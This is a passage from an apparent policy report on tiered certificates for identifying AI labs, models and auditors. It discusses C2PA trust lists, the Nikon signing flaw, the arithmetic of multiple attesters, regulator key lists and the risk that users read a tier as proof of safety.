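Attribute certificates fit Tier 4 less well. An attribute certificate can identify its holder by a fingerprint, but Farrell and colleagues allow this only for a public key or a certificate, so the hash of a model's weights would have to go in the list of attributes. They prefer to identify the holder by the serial number of its ordinary certificate, but that number changes at every renewal. A statement about a 2029 model would soon refer to an expired certificate, so the sample certificates use company numbers.

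Few programs can read attribute certificates. Their best-known use was probably in scientific computing networks, where they showed which experiment a physicist belonged to. An AI scheme could use the same design with a newer format.

#### The C2PA trust list

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for signed records of where a picture or other file came from. A camera can sign a photograph when taking it, and an editing program can add a record of each change. According to C2PA (2025), its official trust list dates from January 2024. The coalition first kept the list internally and now runs it as part of a programme open to the public.

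According to C2PA, the CAs on the list can issue certificates only to products that its conformance programme has evaluated and approved. The body that grants the status therefore also controls the list, as tier 3 requires. Naming the person or company behind a picture requires a separate signed statement, which CAWG's *Identity Assertion* describes as independent of the product's own signature.

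C2PA has two assurance levels. Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* defines a level as the confidence that a product's signed claims reflect its intended behaviour. Applicants describe how the product creates and stores its keys and how it resists abuse. In the first phase, according to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), they also self-declared that they met the requirements, because audits were complex and the organisers wanted to launch quickly. The designers of an AI scheme would face the same pressure. If a tier began with self-declaration and later required audits, the two versions would need different labels so that people could tell which holders had been audited.

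Signing can be abused even when the keys are safe, as happened with Nikon. The company added signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025 (Nikon, 2025). A photographer, Adam Horshack, then found a way to make the camera sign images fraudulently. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes an email in which Nikon said it had confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon decided to revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued.

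Honest photographers therefore lost their certificates too. heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* notes that several checking sites continued to accept the falsified images. The equivalent at Calder Ridge would be a release system that signed whatever file an employee gave it. Separate tier 4 statements for each file would limit the damage, because the lab could withdraw only the one for the wrong file.

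### How the tiers would handle known failures

| Failure | Tier 1: address | Tier 2: legal entity | Tier 3: role | Tier 4: one model or audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike name | Impostor passes | Shows another company, or the impostor has no certificate | Impostor has no role to show | No statement links the fake files to the real lab |
| Seized domain | Hijacker passes | Stops the hijacker, unless the issuer contacts the company by email at that domain | Holds, if the agency uses contact details from its own files | Existing statements still hold, since they name a file and not an address |
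| Namesake company | Passes | Passes, with a different number | Depends on whether the role list includes company numbers | Shows that another company developed the model |
| Failed issuer | Forger can make any tier 1 certificate | Forger can make any tier 2 certificate | Holds, if a separate body signs with separate keys | Holds, under the same condition |
| Unqualified auditor | Passes | Passes | Stops the auditor only if the body examines applicants | Shows how little the auditor looked at, to anyone who reads the scope |

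Tier 1 stops none of the five. Tier 2 lets someone identify a namesake, but only if they compare the number with one they already have. The higher tiers do better mainly because other organisations sign them, so an impostor has to deceive several organisations. That advantage would disappear if one company issued all four tiers, as eMudhra did with its grades.

A patient fraudster could still obtain genuine certificates in tiers 1 to 3. He could register a shell audit firm, wait three years, obtain a tier 2 certificate and then add himself to a register with no entry checks. For a tier 4 audit certificate, he would also need a developer to confirm his appointment. Calder Ridge would have no reason to do that for a stranger, but a dishonest lab might be willing to.

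The engineer's software would also need a rule such as "install nothing from a listed developer without tier 4". Otherwise it could accept an unsigned fake, because there would be no signature to check.

### What a second attester adds

Suppose that two attesters each wrongly accept 1% of the impostors who apply to them. If their mistakes are independent and the scheme requires both to agree, the chance that an impostor gets through is:

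0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

If two attesters each wrongly certify 1% of impostors, and their errors are independent, requiring certificates from both would let through one impostor in 10,000 instead of one in 100. If an engineer's program accepted a certificate from either attester, the chance would rise to 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, which is worse than with one attester. Requiring both would also turn away more honest applicants. If each attester wrongly refuses 1% of them, about 2% will fail at least one check.

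Independence is the doubtful part. Suppose that a share s of impostors have a false entry in the company register, which both attesters believe, and that each attester also makes its own unrelated mistake with probability e. The chance that both accept an impostor is:

s + (1 − s) × e²

With s and e both at 0.5%, each attester alone still has an error rate of about 1%. Together they accept about 0.5% of impostors, which is 50 times the rate for independent attesters. The second attester only halves the risk, and it would not reduce the risk at all if every mistake came from the register.

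A vLEI and a class 2 certificate come close to this bad case. GLEIF explains that LEI issuers check the details a company gives them against public registers. A CA can consult the same register or accept the LEI. Someone who had persuaded the registrar to list him as director of a dormant company could pass both checks.

The attesters may even be the same firm. In September 2026, GLEIF appointed eMudhra to help organisations obtain and maintain LEIs using the checks it already runs on its customers, as Macdonald (2026) reports in *GLEIF appoints eMudhra Validation Agent to strengthen corporate identity trust*, so a customer's LEI and certificate could depend on the same check by the same staff. eMudhra's weak keys came to light a month after the appointment.

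Adding an attester would help more if it had evidence the others lacked. Harrowgate has had months of payments and technical calls from Calder Ridge, and someone who had hijacked a dormant company would have no such history. Harrowgate and a CA might still both be fooled, for instance if they sent their questions to the same hijacked email domain.

### Alternatives to a hierarchy

Calder Ridge could publish its own key on its website, in its papers and in its contracts. This costs almost nothing and needs nobody's permission. It works well for customers who already know the lab, but badly for newcomers, who may be looking at an impostor's website. Someone who hijacks the lab's domain can also replace the key on the website, though not in papers that people have already downloaded.

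Alternatively, a regulator could publish a signed list of each company's number, domain and key fingerprint, which could fit on a page. Illinois could add these details to its planned list of large developers. The list would need no commercial CA, and software makers could build it into their programs. But it would cover only the companies that the law covers, and a mistake or a political decision by the regulator would affect everyone who used it.

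A list could also combine the two methods. Paquin, in *Trust lists*, suggests that a C2PA list could point to a place where each organisation keeps its own keys, so the list would stay fairly stable when keys changed. A list of AI labs that did this would save the regulator work, but a hijacker who took over the place where Calder Ridge kept its keys could add his own. A list that included the fingerprints would take more work to update but would be much harder to subvert.

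Labs and auditors could instead vouch for one another, as users of the encryption program PGP have done since the 1990s. By default, a popular version of PGP accepts a stranger's key if one person the user fully trusts has signed it, or three the user partly trusts. This could work among leading labs, whose staff know one another. Outside that circle, a fraudster can easily invent three endorsers, much as the owner of the fake Privacy Filter seems to have invented its admirers. A new lab would also have to ask its competitors to vouch for it.

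A regulator's list with key fingerprints looks like the best starting point for frontier developers, because it is cheap and there are so few of them that a hierarchy would add little. Certificates suit auditors better, because there will be more of them, they will work across borders, and their status will change more often.

Different trades could also have separate lists. Paquin's *Trust List Information* discusses signers who are missing from C2PA's list but appear on another, such as one for news publishers from the press standards body IPTC. It proposes that a file could link to the list its signer belongs to. Auditors could have their own list too, but a link supplied by the signer proves nothing unless the reader's software is set to trust that list.

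### Objections

Cost is a fairly weak objection to the lower tiers. An LEI usually costs around $50 to $100 a year. Each vLEI issuer sets its own additional fees for the credential, but these are unlikely to matter to a frontier lab. Tier 4 is expensive because someone has to examine training records or carry out an audit. A scheme could limit this expense by requiring tier 4 only for models above a legal threshold.

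The exclusion of small developers is more serious. A student who releases a model has no company and may have good reasons not to give a name. GLEIF lets a one-person company use a single signer, but it still requires a company. Attribute certificates offer a partial answer, since the format Farrell and colleagues describe lets a certificate refer to a public key instead of a name. For example, someone who had repeated a pseudonymous developer's compression could certify the result for that key without knowing who held it. This helps only if model-sharing sites treat the lower tiers fairly. A site that ranked models by tier, or hid those without tier 2, would in effect exclude these developers even if it didn't ban them.

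Whoever runs the scheme would have power over who counts as a developer or an auditor. Google could drop eMudhra within weeks because a CA has no right to a place in Chrome, and few people would want a private company to treat an AI lab's critics or auditors that way. Separate certificates for identity and role would reduce the danger, since a body that withdraws a role couldn't take away the holder's identity. Published reasons and a right of appeal would reduce it further, but they would slow the removal of real frauds.

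Having several competing roots would limit each operator's power but would bring back the weakest-link problem. GLEIF instead uses one root for the whole vLEI system, so a company that GLEIF refused could not get a vLEI elsewhere. This is probably tolerable for tier 2, because the company could still use a CA. Tier 3 should have a separate root for each authority, and software should accept each root only for the roles its authority controls.

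Rival states already accept one another's checks on legal identity to a surprising degree. GLEIF, a foundation based in Switzerland, has nine issuers, and at least three are Chinese. It accepts China's cyberspace ID, as well as Indian and European identity schemes, as proof of who a company's keyholders are. Identity Week's *GLEIF confirms the Shanghai Electronic Certification Authority* describes the approval of one Chinese issuer as helping cross-border trade. Each credential refers to its issuer's own credential, so a hospital that distrusts an issuer can set its software to reject the credentials that issuer grants.

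Roles are harder, because they depend on law and politics. Beijing and California have no reason to accept each other's opinion of an auditor. A certificate can avoid the dispute by naming the authority that approved the auditor and letting readers decide whose approval they want. Two governments could still disagree about what an audit meant, but they would know they had the same report on the same model.

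The hardest objection to answer is that people will take a high tier as proof of safety. GLEIF warns that a valid vLEI does not mean that a company is honest, safe to do business with or compliant with the law. Readers may overlook this warning as easily as CAs' disclaimers about class 1 certificates. In the sample auditor certificate, Penhallow found that Calder Ridge had missed two of its commitments, but the certificate is still in tier 4, as it would be if Calder Ridge had met them all. A green badge with a "4" on it would therefore mislead readers.

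Programs should therefore never show the tier number to readers. The engineer's screen could say "Penhallow checked this release against Calder Ridge's own rules and found two failures", and list below that the subjects the audit excluded. Some people would still notice only that there had been an audit. The browser experiments give little reason to expect people to read carefully, so the hospital would do better to decide in advance which findings are acceptable and have its software block the rest.
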